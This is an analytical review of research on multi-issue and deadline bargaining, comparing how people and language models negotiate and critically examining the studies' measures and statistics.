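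Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, had people bargain over both which issues to include in a deal and what to pay. People often traded the efficient set of issues despite lacking information, but good agreements depended on rules that let them make offers for bundles. Successful negotiators also tended to meet the other side's latest demand halfway. Splitting the difference is therefore compatible with an efficient deal if it sets the price of a well-chosen bundle instead of the outcome on each issue. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, also recommend offers that cover several issues, as a way for people who don't trust each other to reach joint gains.

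A taste for equality is unlikely to explain most missed trades, though some people may like compromises. In Bone (2006), pairs chose among three agreements, one favouring each player and one a costly compromise, and they chose the compromise rather often. But in Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, people avoided equal earnings when another agreement was better for both. Ignorance of the other side's priorities fits better with the results of Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), *Team negotiation*, in which negotiators exchanged more information, judged the other side's interests more accurately and earned higher joint profit when at least one side was a team than when both sides were individuals.

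*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that negotiators who cared about the other side's outcome reached higher joint gains only when they were also reluctant to yield, or when the studies did not specify how reluctant they were. A negotiator who yields easily can settle before finding a trade between issues that benefits both sides. Language models seem especially likely to have this problem because developers train them to be helpful.

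### Car deals with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can exploit knowledge of the other side's priorities. Qwen3-235B played both the buyer and the seller of a car, negotiating ten terms that included price, delivery time, trade-in value, vehicle model, interior, warranty and service. The researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025.

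For each trial, a program randomly drew the weight each side gave each term. A lower price always favored the buyer and a higher one the seller, but the two sides could have the same preferred interior or different ones. A side's utility was the weighted sum of the terms, on a scale from 0 for its worst permitted contract to 1 for its ideal. The prompt sorted the terms into critical, important and flexible instead of giving the model these weights. In some conditions, a model also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

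These are the average utilities, with 100 trials per condition:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Qwen buyer | Qwen seller | Qwen, no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek, no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

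Telling the Qwen seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 (more than three times its standard error) and lowered the seller's by 0.044 (less than twice its standard error). With DeepSeek, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These results are good evidence that the information did not help the seller, but weaker evidence that it hurt the seller.

The Qwen seller also failed to reach a deal more often when it was informed. The utilities appear to cover only trials that ended in agreement. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the Qwen buyer's average hardly changes, from 0.566 to 0.561, while the seller's falls from 0.388 to 0.314. With DeepSeek, the buyer still gains after this adjustment because the deal rate stayed about the same. The Qwen seller's extra failures may be due to chance, though, since two sets of Qwen trials in which neither side was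 informed had no-deal rates of 13% and 5%.

Sellers conceded mainly on the terms with a fixed list of options. When the buyer and seller wanted different vehicle models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred vehicle model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average in deals where the buyer conceded.

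The interface may have contributed to this. When a model countered on some terms, the program copied the remaining terms from the other side's offer. A seller that answered only on price therefore accepted the buyer's terms on interior and warranty by default. In the conversations Cosentino and colleagues print, the buyer speaks first, which would give it more chances to set these defaults.

The scale also makes the split look somewhat more lopsided than it was. Buyers could pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and sellers could accept between $25,000 and $55,000. At $35,000, halfway through the overlap, the buyer is 40% of the way from its worst price to its best, and the seller is only 33% of the way. A buyer's 0.65 and a seller's 0.45 therefore aren't directly comparable, though this can't explain why buyers so often got their preferred interior.

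### Priorities had little effect on the price

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was strongly related to the first price named and only weakly related to how much price mattered to either side. If the two sides had been logrolling, a seller to which price mattered most should have ended up with a higher price and conceded on other issues.

The weak relation to priorities is the more telling result, because an opening price can also carry information about what a party will accept. But the test is a little unfair to the models, which saw only whether price was critical, important or flexible and so couldn't respond to differences in weight within a category. The best price for a trade also depends on how much the seller cares about price compared with the buyer, and that comparison can be hard to see when each side's weight is plotted separately.

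A failure to notice the other side's priorities doesn't explain the result. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the negotiators' written reasoning, then checked whether each belief named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. In one trial, the informed buyer noted at the start that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service but didn't care much about the trade-in value or down payment, and concluded that it could push on those two. The prompt listed these priorities, so this mostly shows that the model read and remembered them. Uninformed models also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that they inferred the priorities.

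### Measuring give and take in each turn

To see what happened between the beliefs and the final contracts, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers whenever a model revised its offer.

Concession toward the partner measures how far the new offer moves in the direction that the model believes the other side wants. For each term that the model mentions when reasoning about the other side, let *d* be +1 if it believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less, and let Δ be the change in the model's own offer. Then:

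concession toward the partner = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the mentioned terms

Own gain measures whether the same revision improves the model's position on its own *K* most important terms. With *s* equal to +1 for a term it wants to raise and −1 for one it wants to lower:

own gain = average of *s* × Δ over those *K* terms

Cosentino and colleagues expected a strategic negotiator to give the other side something and take something in the same offer, scoring above zero on both. But when a model made a concession, its own gain was usually near zero or negative. The researchers conclude that the models accommodate the other side without getting anything in return.

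A near-zero own gain doesn't establish that, because a negotiator who logrolls perfectly can score zero. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example opens by demanding its way on both payment and delivery, then gives up delivery completely and holds firm on payment. Its concession is 1, and its own gain on payment is 0 because it was already asking for the best payment date. If the shop accepts, each side gets 80 points. The supplier could have scored a positive own gain only by starting with a more modest demand on payment and raising it later.

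Compensation for a concession can also come in the other side's next offer. If a seller adds accessories and the buyer then offers a higher price, the two have made a trade, but the seller's gain for the turn in which it added the accessories doesn't include the higher price. To test whether models get something in return for their concessions, one would have to look at what the partner does next.

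A negative own gain is more informative because it means a model gave ground on its own priorities, but ordinary haggling also produces it. For example, if price is critical to a seller, and the seller mentions that the buyer wants a lower price and then cuts its price, the cut both raises its concession and lowers its own gain.

These problems matter less when comparing conditions, because the same measure is applied to the same role. The Qwen seller's own gain on concession turns fell most when only the seller knew the other side's priorities, and the Qwen buyer's was lower when only the buyer knew them. This suggests that having this information made a model more likely to give up its own priorities. DeepSeek sellers also had negative own gain, but DeepSeek buyers had a slightly positive one when only the seller was informed, so the seller's failure seems more general than the buyer's.

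### Requiring an explicit trade

In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to write a plan before each offer, naming a term to give up, a term to ask for and a concrete package. They measured the distance between each agreement and the nearest Pareto-efficient one, on the same 0-to-1 utility scales:

| Condition | Qwen, distance | Qwen, no deal | DeepSeek, distance | DeepSeek, no deal |
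|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| Uninformed, with plan | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The plan made no clear difference to efficiency in either model, and one printed exchange suggests why. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Each message proposes a sensible trade, but the seller rejects the allowance the buyer had just asked for and ignores the down payment it had offered.

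The instruction may also have added little, because every model's standard prompt already included advice to concede on flexible terms to win critical ones, and not to give things away without getting something back. The experiment therefore tests whether writing the trade down helps a model that already has this advice. The prompt also stressed that making a deal was important, which may have encouraged the models to concede.

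Information did improve efficiency. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the distance fell by about a third in both models, a difference of more than three standard errors. The models evidently used the information to find agreements that were better overall, even though the informed side didn't reliably benefit. Part of the improvement could still come from selection, because informed pairs more often ended without an agreement and the distance was measured only for agreements.

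Splitting both issues evenly in the 80-and-20 example would leave the two sides about 0.36 from the nearest efficient agreement. The car deals were much closer than that, but their priorities were random, which usually leaves less to gain from trading than perfectly opposite priorities do. Cosentino and colleagues don't report how far from efficient the car deals would have been if the two sides had split every term down the middle, so we can't tell from the distances how much of the possible gain from logrolling the models captured.

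### Evidence from newer models

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) finds a larger shortfall across 160 commercial tasks in a system called AgenticPay. The paper divides each side's gain by the largest total gain the task allows, so the two shares add up to 1 when a contract is fully efficient. In a game about price alone, every agreement would reach 1. Claude's contracts came within 0.05 of full efficiency in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%.

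Far fewer contracts were both efficient and reasonably fair. A contract counted as fair if the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20, which on a fully efficient contract means that each side gets at least about 28% of the total. Claude met both conditions in 8.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%, so Claude's advantage in efficiency came mostly from lopsided contracts. A contract can miss the efficient range because the parties split every issue in half, but also because they traded badly or overlooked an option, so these low rates don't establish that the models split every issue in half.

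With several issues, a model also has to add up what a package is worth to it, and some newer models fail at this. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five parties negotiate five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 packages. A package needed four of the five votes to pass, and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum acceptable total, equal to what it could get without a deal.

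Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those agreements, a party accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning, it reached agreement in 95.5% of games, and a party accepted less than its minimum in about 15% of those agreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning never accepted less than its minimum, but it reached agreement in only 47% of games. A high agreement rate over several issues can therefore mean that models are voting for packages they should reject, which is a more basic error than missing a trade.

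### Accepting the first plan or repeating a poor one

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a different multi-issue problem, in which two models draw on a shared stock of resources. Each has private projects that need particular combinations, such as three units of wood and two of stone. Each model can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases separately. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each, in same-model or mixed pairs.

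Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information. Pairs of models still reached the best joint result in only 33% of rounds when their goals conflicted most, and in 70% when their goals were fully compatible.

Equal division, the clearest equivalent of compromising issue by issue, explains few of the suboptimal results. The two models requested identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds (about 6% of all rounds) had a suboptimal result.

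Models sometimes accepted the first proposal before they knew enough to judge it. In 12.9% of rounds, one model told the other exactly how much of a resource to take, usually at the start of the conversation. In the first round of games where the scenario stayed the same, the other model followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. Over all rounds, it followed about a third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44%, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

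Yao and colleagues say this early compliance leads to worse results, but their data only partly support this. About 60% of the first-round proposals that a model followed led to the best joint result, compared with about half of all rounds. Accepting early looks worse in games where the scenario changed every round, where only about 41% of accepted proposals led to the best joint result. Since the researchers didn't assign the proposals, good proposals may have been easier to accept.

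Pairs' tendency to repeat suboptimal allocations is a clearer weakness. When the scenario stayed the same, 339 rounds ended with a workable but suboptimal allocation that the pair could have improved in the next round. In 29.2% of these cases, the pair repeated it unchanged. Pairs almost never repeated an allocation that had exceeded the supply, so they corrected obvious failures much more reliably than workable but suboptimal allocations.

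Some of this repetition may be sensible caution. Pairs exceeded the supply in 15.7% of all rounds. If a new plan carried that risk and otherwise always reached the best possible result, it would earn 84.3% of that result on average, slightly less than repeating an allocation that earns 85%. The risk is probably lower, though, for a pair that has already coordinated successfully.

Repeated rounds also let the two sides trade over time. If the best joint result favours one side, they can take turns benefiting. But the side with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and pairs kept alternating for all four rounds in 2.2% of games.

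To test whether missing information was the problem, Yao and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini about each other's projects before they began to talk. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, and the average joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But when pairs could have improved a poor allocation, they repeated it 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%, and they reached the best joint result no more often than before.

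## Deadlines and the timing of agreement

When people bargain against a deadline, many settle just before it. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) studied the same pattern in the laboratory. According to Gneezy and colleagues, the pattern was much more consistent across versions of the bargaining task than other features of the outcome were.

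### Why people wait and what it costs them

One reason to wait is that the last offer before a deadline is take-it-or-leave-it. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 96 people who divided 25 tokens in pairs. One player made offers, each higher than the last, and the other could accept, reject or wait for a better one. If the first player stopped raising the offer, both got nothing.

Without a deadline, a proposer who cared only about money would always rather give up one more token than end the game, so the other player could hold out for 24. A deadline reverses this, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token.

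People moved in the predicted direction but stayed far from either extreme. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. Deadlines also reduced the agreement rate, from 87% without a deadline (262 of 300 games) to 80% with three minutes (359 of 450) and 78% with one minute (351 of 450).

In the wider literature, time pressure has tended to help people agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled experiments with different forms of time pressure and found that high pressure brought more concessions, more cooperation and more agreements. The effect on negotiators' strategy was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and weaker when the opponent was inflexible. Inflexibility may also explain why deadlines reduced agreement in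 the token game, where the proposer had a good reason not to concede until the end.

The effect of time pressure can also depend on whether negotiators have to answer to others, as it did in the experiment reported in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*. Time pressure made people in that experiment less competitive when they bargained only for themselves.

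Agreements reached under time pressure may also be worse. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) proposes that people in a hurry process information less carefully, rely more on rules of thumb and find fewer trades between issues. Its two experiments traced the change in information processing to a stronger desire for a quick, definite answer.

### Larger concessions, readier acceptance and later agreement

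A deadline can affect how much negotiators concede, how readily they accept offers and when they reach agreement, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a seller is asking 54 and a buyer is bidding 50 in round nine of ten. The seller might make a larger concession, dropping to 51 after coming down by only 1 each round. Or the buyer might accept more readily, agreeing to a price of 54 that it would have refused in round three. In the strict sense, the deadline effect means that an unusually large number of negotiations close in the last rounds.

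None of these guarantees the others. A boulware negotiator makes its largest concessions late because its concession curve is set that way, but its opponent may still refuse them. A model that accepts offers readily from the start could close every deal by round four, which is the opposite of a deadline effect.

### Hiring negotiations against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiating seven issues: salary, starting date, location, vacation, training budget, first salary review and the start of insurance. Each side had a secret point value for every option on each issue, and an outside option worth 4,500 points.

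The two models had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, so a 93-word message used up about 37 seconds. It also deducted the time a model spent generating its answer. The prompts described the deduction for speech, but the models had no clock.

In the basic condition, the models learned the total time once, at the start. In the other condition, they also saw the time left at each turn, in a short note such as "137 seconds left". These are the deal rates for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version that powered ChatGPT when the main experiment ran in November 2025, with 100 negotiations per cell:

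| Time limit | Total time only | Time left shown each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

Sehgal and colleagues then compared individual offers, adjusting for the time limit and for how many points each offer gave the recipient. The odds of acceptance were 6.38 times higher when the models could see the time left. Every extra 1,000 points for the recipient roughly doubled the odds, so seeing the time left raised them about as much as adding 2,650 points to the offer, which is more than two steps on the salary scale. This is good evidence that the models accepted offers more readily, because the analysis compares offers of similar generosity.

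It is less clear that the offers themselves stayed the same, because the researchers measured them by adding up both sides' points. This total barely differed between conditions, either for first offers (20,088 points without the countdown and 20,046 with it) or for final ones (19,476 and 19,454). On salary and location, however, one side gains whatever the other loses. Raising the salary from $33,000 to $39,000, for example, moves 1,200 points from the manager to the candidate and leaves the total unchanged. The models could therefore have made much larger salary concessions as time ran out without changing this measure.

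The final figures describe the last offer made, whether or not anyone accepted it. That offer was worth about 19,500 points, more than twice the 9,000 that the two outside options were worth together. Many of the negotiations that ran out of time therefore probably could have ended in a worthwhile deal, although some of these offers may have been too lopsided for one side to accept. The printed deadline instruction also doesn't state what the models get if time expires, so the loss from missing the deadline may not have been obvious.

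On average, the models' final offers also fell short of the best possible agreement, which is worth 23,800 points in total. Choosing a middle option on each of the six issues where the two sides' interests conflict, and the largest training budget, which both want, would give them a total of 20,150 to 20,375. The average final offer was slightly below that range. Incomplete proposals may have lowered the average, but these figures show little sign of logrolling in either condition. Seeing the time left made the models more willing to agree but did not visibly improve their offers.

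### The same negotiation with a turn limit

When the limit was a number of turns, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement in 99% of negotiations with five turns, 98% with six, 99% with seven, 100% with eight and 99% with nine. In the five negotiations that failed, one side chose to take its outside option before the turns ran out.

With a time limit, the same model exchanged an average of 6.7 messages per negotiation when it knew only the total time. That is more than the five turns in which it almost always agreed, so it generally had enough turns to reach a deal.

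A turn limit is easier for a model to handle than a time limit, because the model can count the turns in the conversation and a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one. To follow a clock, it has to estimate how long each message took and keep its own messages short. Sehgal and colleagues therefore use the comparison to rule out a simple inability to negotiate, rather than to measure how well the model perceives time.

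They also removed the charge for speech and shortened the limits, so that only the time spent generating text counted:

| Time limit | Total time only | Time left shown each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
| 120 seconds or more | about 100% | about 100% |

The countdown still helped, so the artificial speaking speed did not produce the main result. The countdown made a very large difference at 30 seconds and none when there was plenty of time.

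People in these experiments can usually see the time, so the gap between the two columns does not show that models handle deadlines worse than people. Gneezy and colleagues displayed a running clock even in the games without a deadline. It is fairer to compare such experiments with the condition in which the model sees the time left. No people took part in the hiring negotiations, so it is unknown how many deals they would have closed in 240 seconds.

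### Models that talked or reasoned for too long

Nine other model configurations played the same game. The last two columns below come from the condition in which the models knew only the total time:

| Model | Deals, total time only | Deals, time left shown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 |
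| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 |

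The countdown raised the deal rate in most rows, but only five of the ten differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The number of messages explains much of the variation in this table. Every configuration with fewer than 3.5 messages reached agreement in less than 4% of its negotiations, with or without the countdown. Three messages allow only an opening offer, a counter-offer and one reply, which is very little for settling seven issues.

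Some models used up their time reasoning. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of private reasoning before each message, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning generated about 2,500. Sehgal and colleagues set both aside because a model that sends very few messages reveals little about how it responds to a deadline.

The same caution should apply to models that wrote overly long messages. GPT-5.1 did hardly any private reasoning, but its average message of 216 words took 86 seconds to "speak", more than a third of the shortest limit. Claude without reasoning was almost as wordy. The researchers suggest that Claude's main weakness may be negotiating itself, and its first offers lend this some support. Without reasoning, they were worth only about 10,300 points in total, roughly half as much as those of the GPT models. Running Claude under a five-turn limit, where message length doesn't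 matter, would help separate the effect of long messages from that of weak negotiating.

Talking for too long is also, in a sense, a failure to adapt, because the prompts included the speaking speed and a negotiator with four minutes left should say less. Even with a countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest shortened its average message only from 93 words to 87, which saved about two and a half seconds per turn.

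Qwen3-8B without reasoning did almost equally well with and without the countdown, and the researchers don't know why. Among the models that closed many deals, it wrote by far the shortest messages, so time may have constrained it less. Its deal rate also didn't rise steadily with longer time limits.

Sehgal and colleagues tested one other scenario, in which a start-up negotiates eight issues with an animator. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals with deadlines of 240 or 300 seconds. At 360, 420 and 480 seconds, it closed 3%, 5% and 4% of negotiations with the countdown and none without it. The difference across these three deadlines, 12 deals in 300 negotiations against none in 300, is unlikely to be luck, but so few deals give very little indication of how large the benefit is.

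### Urgent reminders and mental arithmetic

The countdown might help because it shows a model how much time is left, or because it reminds the model that there is a deadline. To separate these explanations, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number with a fixed sentence, repeated at every turn, saying that the deadline was approaching and that GPT-5.1-chat-latest should act with urgency. The model closed even more deals than with the countdown, and the difference was clearest at 360 seconds.

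That sentence contains no information about the time, and the model received it from its first reply onwards, when most of the time remained. The extra deals therefore show that the model can hurry when told to, but not that it can pace itself. Someone using such a prompt might give up points by settling long before necessary.

In May 2026, the researchers tested two more instructions on three models, with 300 negotiations per cell. One repeated the total limit at every turn. The other told the models to work out the remaining time themselves before acting. Since results had drifted in the meantime, they reran the original conditions alongside each test:

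| Added instruction | Model | Deals without it | Deals with it | Deals with time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the total limit | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Repeat the total limit | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Repeat the total limit | GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Work out the time left | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Work out the time left | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
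| Work out the time left | GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the time limit helped much less than showing the time left, so reminders of the deadline can't fully explain the countdown's effect. Working out the time left helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 somewhat and didn't help GPT-5-mini.

The formula in the instruction may be partly responsible. Models were supposed to estimate the number of words exchanged so far and divide by 2.5 to get the seconds elapsed. This leaves out the time spent generating text, which is substantial for GPT-5-mini because it reasons at length. In the original runs, GPT-5-mini negotiations contained about 378 words, or 151 seconds of speech, but the limits averaged 300 seconds and most of these negotiations ran out of time. A model that applied the formula perfectly would have estimated at the deadline that about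 half its time remained. The formula was more accurate for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which spent much less time reasoning.

This can't be the only problem. Without the speech charge, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of its negotiations when it knew only the total time. Still without it, the model closed 21% at 240 seconds, 52% at 300 and 60% at 360 when it was instructed to work out the time left. The calculation takes time, and it may also have led the model to a wrong conclusion about what to do.

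### When models actually agree

All of these results are about whether the models agreed before the limit. The human finding is about when people agree, which a deal rate doesn't measure. A model that always settles on its third turn would close every negotiation under limits of five to nine turns, even though the limit had no effect on it.

Rising deal rates under longer limits aren't evidence of a deadline effect either. A model that ignores time and usually needs between 30 and 60 seconds to reach a deal would close almost no negotiations under a 30-second limit, most under a 60-second limit and all under a two-minute limit. GPT-5.1-chat-latest showed this pattern without the speech charge when it knew only the total time.

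The experiments give indirect evidence that limits can lead to earlier agreement. With a five-turn limit, GPT-5.1-chat-latest nearly always agreed by the fifth turn, while under a time limit it was usually still negotiating after six turns. It reached agreement in 84% of negotiations with a countdown from 30 seconds and in 1% without one. So this model can agree sooner to meet a limit when it can tell where the limit is. These figures don't show that it waits for the limit when it could have agreed earlier, as people often do.

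The acceptance analysis has a similar gap. It compares all offers made with a countdown to all offers made without one, but doesn't account for how much time was left when each offer arrived. It therefore can't show whether the models became more willing to accept as time ran out or were more willing throughout.

To find a deadline effect, a researcher would measure the share of negotiations open at the start of each round that close in that round. If one in five closed each round, 100 negotiations would produce 20 deals in round one and only about 3 in round ten, because fewer would still be open. If 10 of the 13 still open before round ten closed in it, the closing rate would clearly have jumped, even though those deals made up only a tenth of all negotiations. The researcher should then change the limit from ten rounds to six and see whether the jump moves to round six.

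The models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament could bargain for ten rounds and took about six or seven on average. That suggests many of them settled before they had to, but a mix of quick deals and deals at the limit could produce the same average. In Nguyen and colleagues' freight experiment, GPT-OSS 20B closed fewer deals than a script when each played a carrier that waits for the deadline. The model was evidently less reliable at waiting and then settling in time, although the waiting strategy came from the prompt.

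Studies that vary the penalty for delay mostly measure who gets more, as Deng and colleagues did with patient and impatient negotiators and Liang and Xu did with supply contracts. A penalty for each round of delay also creates different incentives from a deadline. Negotiators who lose a tenth of their gains each round have a reason to settle in round one, while those who lose nothing until round ten and everything afterwards have a reason to hold out. Shah and colleagues' seller was under pressure to sell the house quickly but had no final round.

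### Time pressure in a scripted opponent

Zhang and colleagues build time pressure into the opponent in TERMS-Bench. Every negotiation has a maximum number of rounds, and the opponent has a hidden urgency between 0 and 1, which the tested model has to infer from prices and messages. One of the benchmark's three groups of situations, urgency-shift, tests how models adapt to time pressure.

Suppose a scripted seller with a limit of 40 is asking 58. When calm, it closes a fifth of the gap between its price and its limit at each step, so it asks for 54.40 and then 51.52. When urgent, it closes two-fifths of the gap, so its next price is 50.80. A buyer that accepts any price below 52 would agree one step sooner with the urgent seller and pay less, without having noticed the urgency.

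The urgency in this example is entirely scripted. The assumption that urgent negotiators concede more is reasonable and matches the direction of the effect that Stuhlmacher and colleagues found in people. But the designers chose the size of the effect, so the pace of the opponent's concessions can't count as evidence of how language models behave under pressure.

The pressure is also one-sided, because the tested model has a price limit but no urgency of its own, and delay hurts it only if the negotiation fails. It may therefore do best against an urgent opponent by waiting for further concessions, as long as it settles before the last round. In this respect, TERMS-Bench tests whether a model can exploit its opponent's deadline, which is a different skill from meeting its own.

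To help find out why a model fails at this, Zhang and colleagues also run negotiations in which they tell the model the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. If the model earns much more with this information, it had probably been misreading its opponent. If it still settles too early against an opponent it knows to be urgent, it is failing to act on what it knows. In the hiring experiments, an exact countdown helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest less than a plain instruction to hurry, which leaves open whether the model misjudged its own deadline or failed to act on it.

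## How models bargain beside and against people

Most of the findings so far about people and about models come from separate experiments. A few researchers have given people and models the same task. Others have had people bargain against a model, or against an opponent they believed was a model.

### Equal gains from different trades

In Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, each of three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, which the program draws at random between 10 cents and $1. On each of nine turns, one player proposes to swap chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two answer at the same time, and if both accept, the program picks one of them to make the trade. The human players earned $4 plus their gains from one of their two games, for an average of $12.24.

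May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro replayed these games. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

The researchers also wrote a program, which they call a Bayesian agent, that doesn't use a language model. It tracks the private values the other players could have. For each possible trade, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that someone will accept, then proposes the trade with the highest result. It then rules out values that don't fit the answers. For example, if a player refuses to give up four green chips, worth $2, for five blue ones, that player must value a blue chip at 40 cents or less.

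Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the most it could have gained without leaving anyone worse off. With three colours, people reached 59% of this maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%, a negligible difference. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45%, while the Bayesian agents reached 74–80%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals with very different proposals. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and usually stood to gain from the trade. Both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. They earned little from their proposals and lost money on them more often than people did, but other models usually accepted. People refused each other's proposals more often. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their proposals were also often refused.

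The totals can match because a group's total gain doesn't depend on how many green chips change hands. Suppose one player values blue chips at 90 cents and buys five of them from a player who values them at 20 cents:

| Green chips paid for five blue ones | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| 8 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |

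A buyer that gives up eight chips has conceded far more than one that gives up three, but the group's total gain is the same. The total falls when players refuse useful trades, or when an early trade uses up chips needed for a better one later. People refused useful trades more often than GPT-4o did, while GPT-4o often committed its chips too early. The two mistakes seem to have reduced the total gain by about the same amount.

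Qian and colleagues plausibly interpret people's balanced proposals as following fairness norms, and some participants said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But an equal number of chips doesn't mean an equal gain. If the seller in the example had valued blue chips at 45 cents, a five-for-five swap would have earned the buyer $2.00 and the seller only 25 cents. A one-for-one trade is also an easy and sensible guess for someone who doesn't know the other players' values, since the average private value is 55 cents and a green chip is worth 50.

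### Supply contracts and the readiness to agree

In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had models negotiate as suppliers and retailers and compared the results with human results from an experiment by Davis and Hyndman (2021). The two sides had to agree on a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing what demand would be. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, describes eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, with prices and costs that changed at random between negotiations. An early seminar abstract, IÉSEG's *Talking Terms* (2024), identifies the participants as GPT assistants, so at least the first results probably come from models of that period.

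The researchers conclude that models generally bargain like people, using simple rules to decide what to offer and when to concede. The main difference is that models were more inclined to agree. As a result, the two sides of the supply chain together earned more of the available profit, but the split could be less equal. Suppliers' margins shrank as their costs rose, especially with models, which tended to accept less profitable deals.

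Kirshner and colleagues attribute this to a short-sighted view that any agreement is better than none. Whether that view is a mistake depends on the negotiator's other options. A supplier with no other customer and no time left should accept any profitable deal, while one that can make another offer may give up a lot of profit by accepting now.

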